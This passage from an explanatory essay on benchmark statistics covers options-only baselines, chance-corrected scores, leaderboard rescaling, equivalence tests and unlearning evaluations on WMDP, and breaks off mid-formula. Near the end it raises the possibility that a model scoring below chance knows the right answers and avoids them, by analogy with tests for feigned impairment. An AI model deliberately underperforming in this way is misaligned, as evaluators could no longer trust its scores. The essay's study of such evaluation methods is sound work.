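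The hypotheses in *CamSpokenNLI* were each written with a label already in mind, which may have influenced the wording. For example, no neutral hypothesis contains a negation word, while 16% to 29% of the others do. *CamSpokenNLI* notes that this difference doesn't fully explain the hypothesis-only scores. Models that saw only the premises stayed close to chance, as expected if the clues were in the hypotheses.

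The study ran twelve such comparisons, including tests where a model trained on one language variety answered items in the other. None was significant, and the smallest p-value (0.212) came from a run in which the hypothesis-only model did better. The test is too small to show that the premises are useless to the model. In one comparison, the two runs differed on 45 items, and significance at the 0.05 level would have required a split of at least 30 to 15, a difference of 13 percentage points.

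### Questions without their documents

When a test asks about documents, the natural baseline is to ask the questions without the documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) did this for a benchmark about 800 PDF files. The questions have open answers, so there is no 1/*k* chance level. Six models, told to guess when unsure, answered between 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 15.2% (GPT-5) of the questions correctly, averaging 11.2%.

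The study attributes about 3 points of this average to luck on yes-or-no and two-choice questions, and about 8 to facts the models already knew. The estimate for luck is probably too low. The published counts show that the study attributed half of each model's *correct* answers to such questions to luck, but if a model guessed at random every time, all of its correct answers would be due to luck. Counting all of them would raise luck's share to about 6 points and reduce the share from prior knowledge to about 5.

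The total matters more than the split. The study notes that a model given the documents can score above 80%, so at least 65 percentage points of such a score depend on them. Here the baseline supports the claim that the benchmark measures document use.

### Whether memorisation explains options-only scores

A model whose training data included a benchmark may have memorised which option in each set is correct. Cao and colleagues argue that this is the main reason for high options-only scores. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks in English and Chinese, and most scored well above guessing. InternLM-2.5-7B reached 74.9% on HellaSwag from the options alone, compared with 89.2% with the question.

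To find the cause, they first shuffled the options. This hardly changed the scores (the ARC average went from 38.37% to 38.19%), so a preference for certain letters is an unlikely explanation. Next, they kept each correct answer but replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's MMLU score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, so the model was not just picking answers that sound right in isolation.

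Finally, they trained models on the test questions from 15 subjects and used 15 other subjects as a control group. These are the options-only scores:

| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects, before | Trained subjects, after | Control subjects, before | Control subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 30.8% | 63.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU (Chinese) | 33.3% | 62.9% | 32.0% | 34.4% |

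The experiment shows that memorisation can produce high options-only scores, but not that it produced the scores of the released models. The drop after replacing the wrong options is also ambiguous, because a model that works out the missing question from the options would also do worse once the options came from different questions. Llama 2's gain of nearly nine points on the control subjects can't come from remembering those questions, so the model must have learned something more general about the test.

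Cao and colleagues recommend removing questions that models can answer from the options alone. Their rule flags a question if a model gets it right in at least two of four shuffled orders. A blind guesser would do that 26% of the time. If a flag from any of the 17 models is enough to remove a question, as their description suggests, 17 independent guessers would remove more than 99% of the benchmark. So the lower scores they report on the remaining questions are a poor measure of how much shortcuts inflated the original scores.

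Ovcharov tested directly for memorisation and found little sign of it. He hid one wrong option from each question and asked the model to reproduce it. Knowing the law wouldn't help, because the examiner made up the wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when shown only the options, they did no better on those questions than on others. Memorisation may still be important on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which have been public for much longer.

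### When options-only success reflects knowledge

Balepur and colleagues argue that a high options-only score doesn't always indicate a flaw. A student who has forgotten the question but knows the subject can rule out false statements or work out what the question must have been. Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on three benchmarks, and all of them scored above chance when shown only the options. They then classified 180 written reasoning traces from three of the models on ARC. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated false options or inferred the question.

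When a model chose correctly on ARC, the question it inferred matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that models use the inferred question to choose an answer. A model could produce the same pattern by picking an option first and then inventing a question to fit it, because the invented question will often resemble the real one if the option is right and rarely if it is wrong. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. It passed three standard checks, but the researchers treat it only as soft evidence.

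The prompt in *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, has the same weakness, because the model must choose an answer before guessing the missing question.

Results from O'Brien and colleagues support the same view with different evidence. Their strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions in WMDP-Bio and by 9 points on the robust questions. If the shortcut questions depended only on cues such as length, the filter should have barely affected them, so knowledge of biology evidently helps with them. Those models could see the questions, however, so a direct test would compare the filtered and unfiltered models on the options alone.

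Other experiments could separate the explanations further:

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter preference | Put the correct answer in every position | The average options-only score falls to 1/*k* |
| Surface cue | Rewrite the options to remove the cue, keeping the correct answer correct | The options-only score falls |
| Memorisation | Write new questions in the same style, after the model's training | The options-only score is high only on the old questions |
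| Subject knowledge | Compare similar models trained with and without the subject | The model without it has a much lower options-only score |

A model's success on a benchmark, or even on a single question, can have more than one explanation. One wrong option in the Ukrainian exam misstates the Civil Code by replacing "minor" transactions with "various" ones. A model might reject this option because it has learned the law, or just because the phrase doesn't sound like legal language.

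A model may get a high options-only score by using what it knows, and whether that is a problem depends on what the score is used to claim. Rejecting false statements about biology is part of knowing biology, so such a score is consistent with the claim that a model knows biology. But if the claim is that a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another, a high score without the first sentence counts against it, whatever the model knows.

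## Rescaling scores so that guessing counts as zero

A score of 55% is barely above guessing on a true-or-false test but far above it on a test with ten options. To compare or average such scores, evaluators often convert them to a scale on which guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

On this scale, 55% becomes 0.10 on the true-or-false test and 0.50 on the ten-option test.

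### The know-or-guess model

The formula comes from a simple model of a test-taker who either knows the answer to a question or guesses uniformly at random. If *s* is the share of questions the test-taker knows, then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

The first term is the share of questions known, and the second is the share guessed correctly. Solving for *s* gives the chance-corrected score, which estimates the share known if this model of guessing is right.

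*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) applies this formula to Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model that got 38.6% on GPQA Diamond. The formula gives *s* = 0.136/0.75, or 18.1%. The model would be guessing on the other 81.9% of questions and getting a quarter of those right, so 53% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

That limits how well any measure of the model's confidence can work, because no measure can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi measured how often the model's repeated answers agreed. When a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, agreement was higher for the correct answer in 60.5% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, and the maximum is 73.5% because 53% of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which even a perfect measure would rank above wrong answers only half the time.

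Examiners can also use the equation to set a pass mark. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, point out that the pass mark should depend on the number of options. To require that a candidate know half the answers, an examiner should set it at 75% on a true-or-false test and 60% on a test with five options.

### The old examination formula

Schools made the same correction a century ago by scoring tests as

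right − wrong / (*k* − 1)

A guesser on *k*-option questions gets about *k* − 1 wrong for every one right, so the formula subtracts one point for every *k* − 1 wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the example of someone who answers 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a five-option test and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers suggest 3 correct guesses, so the score is 25 − 3 = 22.

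If nobody leaves a blank, dividing by the number of questions gives the chance-corrected score:

accuracy − (1 − accuracy)/(*k* − 1) = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Kanzow and colleagues trace "right minus wrong" for true-or-false questions to McCall in 1920, and the version for *k* options to Holzinger in 1924. A year later, George Miller (1925), in *Formulas for Scoring Tests*, derived a general rule that starts from the number of questions attempted and subtracts *k*/(*k* − 1) for each wrong answer. This comes to the same thing, because the attempted questions are the right ones plus the wrong ones. (Kanzow and colleagues list it as a different, much harsher rule that starts from the number right. But in Miller's own example, 10 right out of 30 three-option questions scores 0, and under the harsher rule it would score −20.)

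One of Miller's examples was Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US Army gave to recruits in the First World War. Pure guessing on its multiple-choice parts earned about 25 points, enough for a grade of C−. Miller also saw that the correction is unnecessary for ranking people on a single test. It matters when an examiner adds up scores from tests that are not equally easy to guess, and this is still the main reason to use it.

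The old formula could change a ranking if some people left more blanks than others. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied it to 31 language models, which lost 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. On the school science test ARC, the resulting ranking correlated 0.94 with the ranking by accuracy. Rewording the ordinary prompt changed the ranking about as much (a correlation of 0.93). Most models rarely abstained on this test, so the penalty did little more than rescale their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy of 98.1% rescales to 97.5%, which is also what it scored when it could abstain.

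### Partial knowledge and false beliefs

The know-or-guess model has had critics for nearly as long as the formula has existed. In *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, Freeman (1952) listed partial knowledge, the ability to rule out options and a preference for certain answer positions among the things that weaken the model. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the model's central assumption "usually totally implausible", although he thought a different assumption could justify formula scoring.

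Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two. Its accuracy is 50%, so

*s* = (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3

The model doesn't know a single answer, but it gets the same score as one that knows a third of them and guesses the rest. If a test-taker can rule out *e* wrong options on every question, *s* is *e* / ((*k* − 1)(*k* − *e*)):

| Options | Wrong options ruled out | Accuracy | *s* |
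|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 33.3% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 8 | 50% | 0.44 |

Systematic errors push *s* below the share of questions a model can answer correctly without guessing. If that share is 40% on a four-option test, and the model consistently picks a wrong option on another 40% and guesses on the remaining 20%, its expected accuracy is 45% and *s* is only 0.27.

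So *s* can be higher or lower than the share of questions known. Frary considers "correction for guessing" a bad name for the procedure, partly because the result doesn't predict how someone would do on the same questions without answer options. It is safer to read *s* as a score's position on a scale from guessing to perfect.

### Item response theory and kappa

Exam designers often use *item response theory*, which estimates a separate chance level for each question. In its three-parameter model, the probability that a person answers correctly is

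*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. This looks like the know-or-guess equation, with *c* in place of *g*. But *c*, the *guessing parameter*, is an estimate of how often the very weakest test-takers get that question right. It can be below 1/*k* if a wrong option is tempting, or above 1/*k* if some options are obviously wrong. Estimating it requires answers from many test-takers, including weak ones.

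*Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement between two raters, uses the same formula as the chance-corrected score but replaces *g* with the agreement expected from how often each rater picks each answer. If the raters are the model and the answer key, this is the expected accuracy of a random guesser that picks each letter as often as the model does. A program that always answers D on MMLU gets 26.9% right, and its expected agreement is also 26.9%, so its kappa is 0. Its chance-corrected score with *g* = 25% would be 0.025.

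*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a kappa of this kind to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. Correcting for chance matters a lot here because two wrong answers to a question with few options will often match by accident.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models with public weights, used rescaling in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked models by their average on six benchmarks until its retirement in March 2025, which burtenshaw announced on the company's site. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula as

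rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

with any score below *g* set to 0. GPQA has four options, so an accuracy of 60% becomes 46.7, and 31% becomes 8.

*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face rescaled the scores because a model that knows nothing would score 25% on GPQA but about 0 on the two of the six benchmarks that have no answer options. Before rescaling, the lowest average scores were on a set of difficult mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro. After rescaling, they were on the mathematics problems and GPQA, where most models at the time scored close to the guessing level.

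Rescaling can also change the ranking. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test without options and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A's raw average is higher, 26 to 25. On the two-option test, A's 52% rescales to 4 and B's 40% to 0, so B now leads by 5 to 2. (The figures in the post are slightly different and don't follow from the formula.)

For benchmarks made up of several tasks, the leaderboard rescaled each task's score and then averaged the results. MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, has tasks with two, five and three options. Scores of 70%, 40% and 60% on these become 40, 25 and 40, for an average of 35. Averaging before rescaling would give 33.9 if the tasks were the same size, because it gives less weight to tasks that are easier to guess. A reader therefore can't work out the rescaled score from the overall accuracy alone, as the user Ilyasch2 discovered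 after several attempts in *Raw results to normalized results*.

*MuseBench* (2026), a test about the arts, rescales each question by its own number of options. Every question then has equal weight, but the total is noisier, because a wrong answer subtracts a full point on a two-option question and only a ninth of a point on a ten-option question. On a test with 50 questions of each kind, guessers' scores would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 5.9 if the evaluator rescaled the test as a whole.

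### Rescaling also stretches the error

Dividing by 1 − *g* makes differences between models look larger. Hugging Face remarked that the chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 15 points lower on GPQA than the original model (4.9 versus 19.7). In raw accuracy, the drop was about 11 points, from 39.8% to 28.7%. Ratios change even more. Accuracies of 31% and 28% become 8 and 4, so one model seems twice as good as the other.

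The standard error grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − *g*), which is 1.33 for four options and 2 for two. For a score of 31% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points before rescaling and 4.4 after. Putting the rescaled score of 0.08 into the usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), wrongly gives 1.9 points, which makes the score appear about four standard errors above guessing instead of fewer than two.

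Rescaling increases the score's distance from chance and its standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't change the strength of the evidence, and a positive rescaled score may not be significant. A rescaled score of 8 on a four-option test has a p-value of about 0.10 with 100 questions, 0.03 with 200 and 0.00001 with 1,000. The evaluator still has to run the significance test on the number of correct answers, or convert the critical value to the rescaled scale.

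### Setting negative scores to zero

About half of all guessers score below *g*, so their corrected scores are negative. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on testing job applicants, noted that most people who guess will not score exactly zero after the correction. The average over many guessers is still zero, because the positive and negative scores cancel out.

If the evaluator sets the negative scores to 0, the unlucky guessers no longer balance the lucky ones. The average score of a guesser becomes approximately

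0.4 × √(*g* / ((1 − *g*) × *n*))

If negative rescaled scores are set to zero, a guesser averages 0.016 on GPQA Diamond, or 1.6 points on the leaderboard's scale. Testing more guessers doesn't bring the average any closer to zero. Setting negative scores to zero separately for each task raises the average further. On 200 four-option questions, a guesser averages 1.6 points if the evaluator treats them as one test, and 3.3 if the evaluator splits them into four tasks of 50.

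Setting negative scores to zero can also decide a ranking. In Hugging Face's example, model B scored 40% on the two-option test, which rescales to −20. Keeping that negative score would give B an average of −5, and A would lead again with 2. Hugging Face regarded the 40% as bad luck, in which case 0 is a fairer estimate of B's ability than −20. But A keeps its rescaled score of 4, even though its 52% may have been good luck.

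A better approach is to keep negative scores and report the standard error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) does this when measuring how often a model's judgement of its own output agrees with what it was trying to produce, rescaled so that chance agreement is 0. One of GPT-5's scores is −0.05, which is close to chance, and its standard error of 0.16 shows that the measurement is imprecise. If a negative number would confuse leaderboard readers, the evaluator can calculate all the averages first and then display it as 0.

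### Using the wrong guessing rate

If the evaluator uses a wrong rate *g*′ instead of the true *g*, every score changes by

(1 − *s*) × (*g* − *g*′) / (1 − *g*′)

The error from using the wrong chance rate is largest for a guesser and zero for a perfect model. It doesn't change how models rank on that benchmark, but it can change how they rank on an average of several benchmarks. The leaderboard used a chance rate of 10% for MMLU-Pro instead of the true 10.8% to 11.5%, which gave guessers 0.9 to 1.7 points on average, even before negative scores were set to 0.

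Other mistakes can produce a larger error. In the earlier example of a test with equal numbers of two-option and ten-option questions, using 16.7% instead of 30% as the chance level would give guessers an average rescaled score of 16 points instead of zero.

Even with the correct *g*, always giving the same answer can score above zero. In Athreya and Malladi's object task, always picking the first item gives a rescaled score of 8.5 points.

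## Reading scores at or below chance

Suppose a model gets 52 of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond right (26.3%). This is well short of the critical value of 61, so the evaluator can't reject guessing. The model still may not be guessing, because a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 52 or lower about one time in seven.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) points out that researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because a result is not significant. To claim that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to assume that the model has some of it and show that the score is too low to fit that assumption.

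### Supporting a claim of absence

The simplest tool is an *upper confidence limit*. The one-sided 95% limit is the highest true accuracy that would still produce the observed score or a lower one at least 5% of the time. For 52 out of 198, it is about 32%. Under the know-or-guess model, 32% accuracy means knowing about 9% of the answers, so the score is consistent with knowing anywhere from none of the answers to about 18 of them.

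An *equivalence test* uses the limit to decide whether a difference is too small to matter. It cannot confirm that the difference is exactly zero, and *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can. Before running the test, the researcher has to choose the smallest difference that matters. For back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, researchers usually choose 9 mm, because that is the improvement at which patients report feeling slightly better.

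The standard version is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound, then tests whether the true value could lie beyond either one. Rejecting both possibilities establishes equivalence. When the claim is that a model lacks an ability, the upper bound does most of the work. With a margin of five percentage points on a four-option test, the evaluator has to reject a true accuracy of 30% or more:

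P(X ≤ observed score | true accuracy = 30%) ≤ 0.05

| Questions | Highest score that rules out 30% | How often a pure guesser scores that low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 (22.0%) | 29% |
| 198 | 48 (24.2%) | 44% |
| 500 | 132 (26.4%) | 78% |
| 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) | 97% |

On a test with 100 or 198 questions, a score of exactly 25% is not enough to show, by this standard, that a model lacks the ability. A model that guesses would meet the standard only if it were unlucky and scored below 25%. If the evaluator also wants to rule out accuracies of 20% or less, the model has to answer between 222 and 275 of 1,000 questions correctly.

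A score of 274 or 275 out of 1,000 is significantly above 25% and significantly below 30%, so the model probably has some ability, but less than the margin.

The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the score. Otherwise, an evaluator who calculates an upper limit of 32% on a four-option test could choose a margin of eight points so that the result passes. On such a test, a model would average five points above chance if it could answer about 7% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. The right margin depends on what the model will be used for, because that 7% may be negligible on a trivia test but too much on a test of dangerous knowledge.

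### A chance band for robot models

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) sorts scores into above chance, near chance and below chance. It covers seven vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually make these models by training an image-and-text model further on robot data, and the paper investigates how much general knowledge survives that training.

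In their test, Act2Answer, a simulated arm answers each question by putting a cube on one of two pictures, for example the picture of a sheep. The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped the second time. The half-width of the chance band around 50% is

Δ = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *N*)

where *N* is the number of episodes in the category. Most categories have 300 episodes, and the one on celebrities has 140.

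| Score | 300 episodes (Δ = 5.7 points) | 140 episodes (Δ = 8.3 points) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the band | over 55.7% | over 58.3% | Evidence of usable knowledge |
| Within the band | 44.3% to 55.7% | 41.7% to 58.3% | No reliable usable knowledge |
| Below the band | under 44.3% | under 41.7% | Failure to follow the instruction or to make out the pictures |

The phrase "no reliable usable knowledge" needs to be this careful because a model with a true accuracy of 55% would score within the 300-episode band more than half the time.

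The discussion of the results isn't always consistent with the band. In it, SpatialVLA's 55% on celebrities counts as a gain, although the band for that category reaches 58.3%. The claim that no robot model beat chance on symmetry also conflicts with the band, because Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 scored 58% there, above the limit of 55.7%.

When the pictures are swapped, a model that picks the same picture in both layouts gives only one independent answer per question, so 300 episodes count as only 150. Kachaev and colleagues calculate that Δ is then about 8 points. That would put SpatialVLA's 57% on traffic signs back within the band and leave the 58% on symmetry at its edge. The main findings hold with either count. Most models scored between 82% and 91% on colours and close to 50% on emotions, while Magma, the best model, reached 72% on emotions and 94% on celebrities.

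Swapping exposes models that favour one side. SpatialVLA scored 90% on symmetry in one layout and 0% in the other. Its average of 45% is within the chance band, but testing only the first layout would have made the model look excellent.

A score below the band is the hardest to interpret, because a cube that lands on neither picture counts as a failure. If the arm misses both pictures in 20% of episodes and otherwise chooses at random, the expected score is 40%. An evaluator should count the misses separately before concluding that a model chooses the wrong picture more often than the right one.

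### When a score near 25% is the goal

Developers who remove dangerous knowledge from a model hope for a score close to guessing, so for them the claim of absence is the main result. A common test is WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 four-option questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* compares its method on Zephyr-7B with RMU, an earlier method that retrains the model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. The counts and p-values here follow from the published percentages:

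| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Cyber | Correct answers | p-value against guessing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.10% | about 856 | below 0.000001 | 58.90% |
| RMU | 28.20% | about 560 | 0.0007 | 57.50% |
| Gated activation redirection | 26.47% | 526 | 0.07 | 58.05% |

Guessers average 497 correct answers, and the critical value at α = 0.05 is 530. A score of 526 is therefore not significantly above chance, but the upper confidence limit for accuracy is about 28%. The knowledge would count as gone in an equivalence test with a margin of five points, but not with a margin of three. Under the know-or-guess model, the original model knew about 24% of the answers, and the treated model could still know about 4%, or 80 questions.

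These scores don't show that the newer method removes more than RMU, even though only RMU's score is significantly above guessing. The two scores differ by 34 questions. If the two models were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, a difference at least that large would occur about a fifth of the time. McNemar's test on the individual answers would be a better way to compare them.

The newer method also leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. It compares each question with stored clusters of hazardous text, and if the question is similar enough, it rotates the model's activations away from that topic. Anyone who can switch this step off gets the original model back, so a score near 25% is evidence about the system as the developer serves it.

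Another experiment in the same paper shows how a small test can make a method look successful. In TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, researchers train a model on facts about the authors and then remove some of those facts. A statistical test compares the result with a model that never saw the removed facts, and p > 0.05 counts as a pass. With 1% of the facts removed (40 questions), the p-values were 0.77 and 0.92 for two sizes of Llama. With 5% removed (200 questions), they were 0.0014 and 0.0043. The paper notes that removing more facts is harder, but also that the larger sample gives the test more power. Some of the success on 40 questions may therefore be due to a lack of power.

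### Why 25% may be the wrong target

A benchmark for knowledge removal usually comes with a collection of texts to be forgotten. If a model didn't learn the answers from those texts, forgetting them shouldn't lower its score to 25%. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched the texts for long words from each correct answer. They found at least one for 46.1% of the questions in WMDP-Cyber, compared with 92.9% in WMDP-Bio.

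Many of the matches were coincidental. Hu and colleagues examined five of the matching cyber questions and found that the texts helped with only one. Another question matched because its answer mentioned a "special" character in a password and a passage about computer memory contained the word "specially". They estimate that the texts actually help with 10% to 15% of the questions.

The estimate is rough. One-fifth of 46.1% is 9%, slightly below the estimated range, and with a sample of only five, the true share of real matches could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The search could also have missed real overlap, because it ignored words shorter than seven letters. The estimate also helps to excuse the weak result of the paper's own method, which lowered WMDP-Cyber scores by only 3 to 5 points. Even so, if the texts taught 15% of the questions and the model knew all of those, forgetting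 them would lower the score by at most 0.15 × 0.75, or 11 points. Zephyr-7B would then drop from 43% to 32%, so a method that reaches 26% must be suppressing more than those texts taught.

Suppressing more may be what the developer wants, since the aim is to make the model safe and the source of its knowledge hardly matters. But some of the questions aren't dangerous at all. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions rated by hand and judged 20 of them benign, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. A well-targeted method would leave the model able to answer these. They used Gemma 2 9B, which had an initial accuracy of 58%. If it keeps that accuracy on the benign questions and guesses on the rest, its score is

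(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 30%

If the model gets every benign question right, it scores 37%, the same as the paper's own method. Because the sample has only 128 questions, the true share of benign questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, so the first figure could be between 28% and 33%.

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at a lower accuracy of 43.1%, gives about 28%. This is just below the upper limit for the score of 26.47%, so the newer method may or may not have damaged harmless knowledge. But the benign questions are easy, and the original model probably did better on them than on the rest, which would raise the target above 28%.

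Damage to a model can also lower its score to 25%. Easley and Farquhar report that models treated with RMU often produced nonsense such as repeated strings of "of". A model that can no longer answer sensibly will score at chance regardless of what it knows. Evaluators therefore also test general ability, usually with MMLU, but harmless questions from the same field are more informative. The best target is the score of a similar model that never saw the material, if one exists. That score will rarely be 25%, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored about 34% on the robust part of WMDP-Bio.

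### Ability can grow while accuracy stays at chance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On MMLU, one of its examples, models of that time with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while much larger ones scored clearly above chance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from scoring by accuracy. Improvement on some of the same tasks looked gradual when measured using the probability of each option.

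A small example shows how this can happen on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gives each letter a raw score, and the letter's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The model prefers A, which starts at 2, while B, C and D start at 0. As the model learns the subject, it adds the same amount to the score of the correct letter on every question. If each letter is correct equally often, the results are:

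| Amount added to the correct letter | Average probability of the correct letter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 39% | 25% |
| 1.9 | 55% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 59% | 100% |

The model answers A every time until the amount passes 2, so accuracy stays the same while the average probability of the correct letter more than doubles. On a real benchmark the amount would differ between questions, so accuracy would rise less suddenly, but a strong preference for one letter can still hide a lot of learning.

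This is close to what Biggs and colleagues saw in very small models that always chose the same letter. Such a model may not have learned how lettered options work. It might still give the text of the right answer a higher probability than those of the wrong answers, which the cloze format would detect.

An evaluator who has access to the probabilities can measure progress directly:

1. Take the probabilities of the answer letters and divide each by their sum. Early in training, all the letters become more probable as the model learns that a letter should come next, and this step removes that effect.
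2. Average the resulting probability of the correct letter over all questions. If the test places correct answers at random, a model that knows nothing has an expected average of 1/*k*, whatever its favourite letter.
3. Run a permutation test on this average instead of on the number of correct answers.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained many small models on different data sets to predict which data would produce the best larger model. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, measures based on probabilities gave useful predictions from models far too small for accuracy to help much. The formats that Qian and colleagues (2026) compared serve a similar purpose for models early in training.

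Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. Kachaev and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from these activations. On tasks involving emotions, attributes, states and counting, the robot model OpenVLA placed its cube correctly 48% to 51% of the time. Probes on its image-and-text layers reached about 69%, averaged over the tasks probed, and probes on the part that controls the arm reached about 65%. For another model, π0, the corresponding probe accuracies were 65% and 55%. Information about the correct answer seems to be present in the middle of the network but to fade before it can affect the movement.

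These figures come from the best layer in each part, so some of the lead over 50% is due to picking the highest of many scores. A probe also learns from labelled examples and may find a pattern the model never uses. Probes and probabilities can show that a model scoring at chance has relevant information, but they don't show that it can use that information to answer, and a user who takes its top answer is still right 25% of the time.

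### Scores significantly below chance

A score can also be too low for guessing. The *lower critical value* is the largest number of correct answers *c* for which

P(X ≤ *c*) ≤ α

where X is again the score of a guesser. At α = 0.05, the values are:

| Questions | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) | none |
| 100 | 41 (41%) | 17 (17%) | 4 (4%) |
| 500 | 231 (46.2%) | 108 (21.6%) | 38 (7.6%) |

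On 20 ten-option questions, a guesser gets every one wrong 12% of the time, so even a score of zero is not significantly below chance. An evaluator who plans to act on both high and low scores should use α/2 at each end, which moves both critical values further from the chance score.

Very low scores most often have mundane causes, such as a scoring program that counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. Under that rule, a model that guesses but gives no readable answer 20% of the time has an expected accuracy of 20% on a four-option test. On 500 questions that is 100 correct, below the critical value of 108. Recomputing the score on the readable answers alone shows whether refusals and unreadable replies caused the low score.

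Always choosing the same letter can produce a score significantly below chance. A program that always answers A on MMLU scores 22.9%, while the lower critical value for the benchmark's 14,042 questions is 24.4%.

When the answer key is wrong, the best models get the worst scores. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. If a programming error shifts every letter in the key by one place, the model's score falls to about 3%. Scattered mistakes in the key have a much weaker effect, and more than three quarters of the entries would have to be wrong to bring this model below 25%. A score near zero from a strong model is a good reason to check how the program numbers the options.

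Wrong options can also be more attractive than the right one. If a model falls for a popular misconception on 30% of four-option questions and guesses on the others, its expected score is 17.5%. Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong also produces below-chance scores, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 on Ovcharov's filtered exam.

The last possibility is that the model knows the right answers and avoids them.

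### Tests for feigned impairment

Psychologists have long used below-chance scores to catch people who pretend to have lost their memory, sight or hearing. In a *forced-choice test*, the person has to pick from a fixed set of answers. Someone with a genuine impairment can only guess and will score around chance. Someone who is pretending may avoid the right answer so often that they score below chance, which requires knowing the right answer.

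*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. The examiner repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. A person who couldn't tell would be wrong ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

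A run of wrong answers is much weaker evidence against guessing when questions have more options. On ten-option questions, a guesser has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row wrong, and it takes 66 in a row to bring that chance below 0.1%. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives the range of scores consistent with guessing for hearing tests with 2 to 10 options and 2 to 100 trials.

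The test misses many people who pretend. According to Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, a substantial proportion deliberately randomise their answers and so score at chance. The researchers asked 73 people to feign red-green colour blindness and studied whether other patterns, such as how often the answers switched from one option to the other, would reveal the randomisers.

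A short calculation shows how much avoidance the test requires. Suppose a test-taker knows a share *s* of the answers, deliberately gets a share *d* of those wrong, and guesses on the rest. The expected score is

*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)*g*

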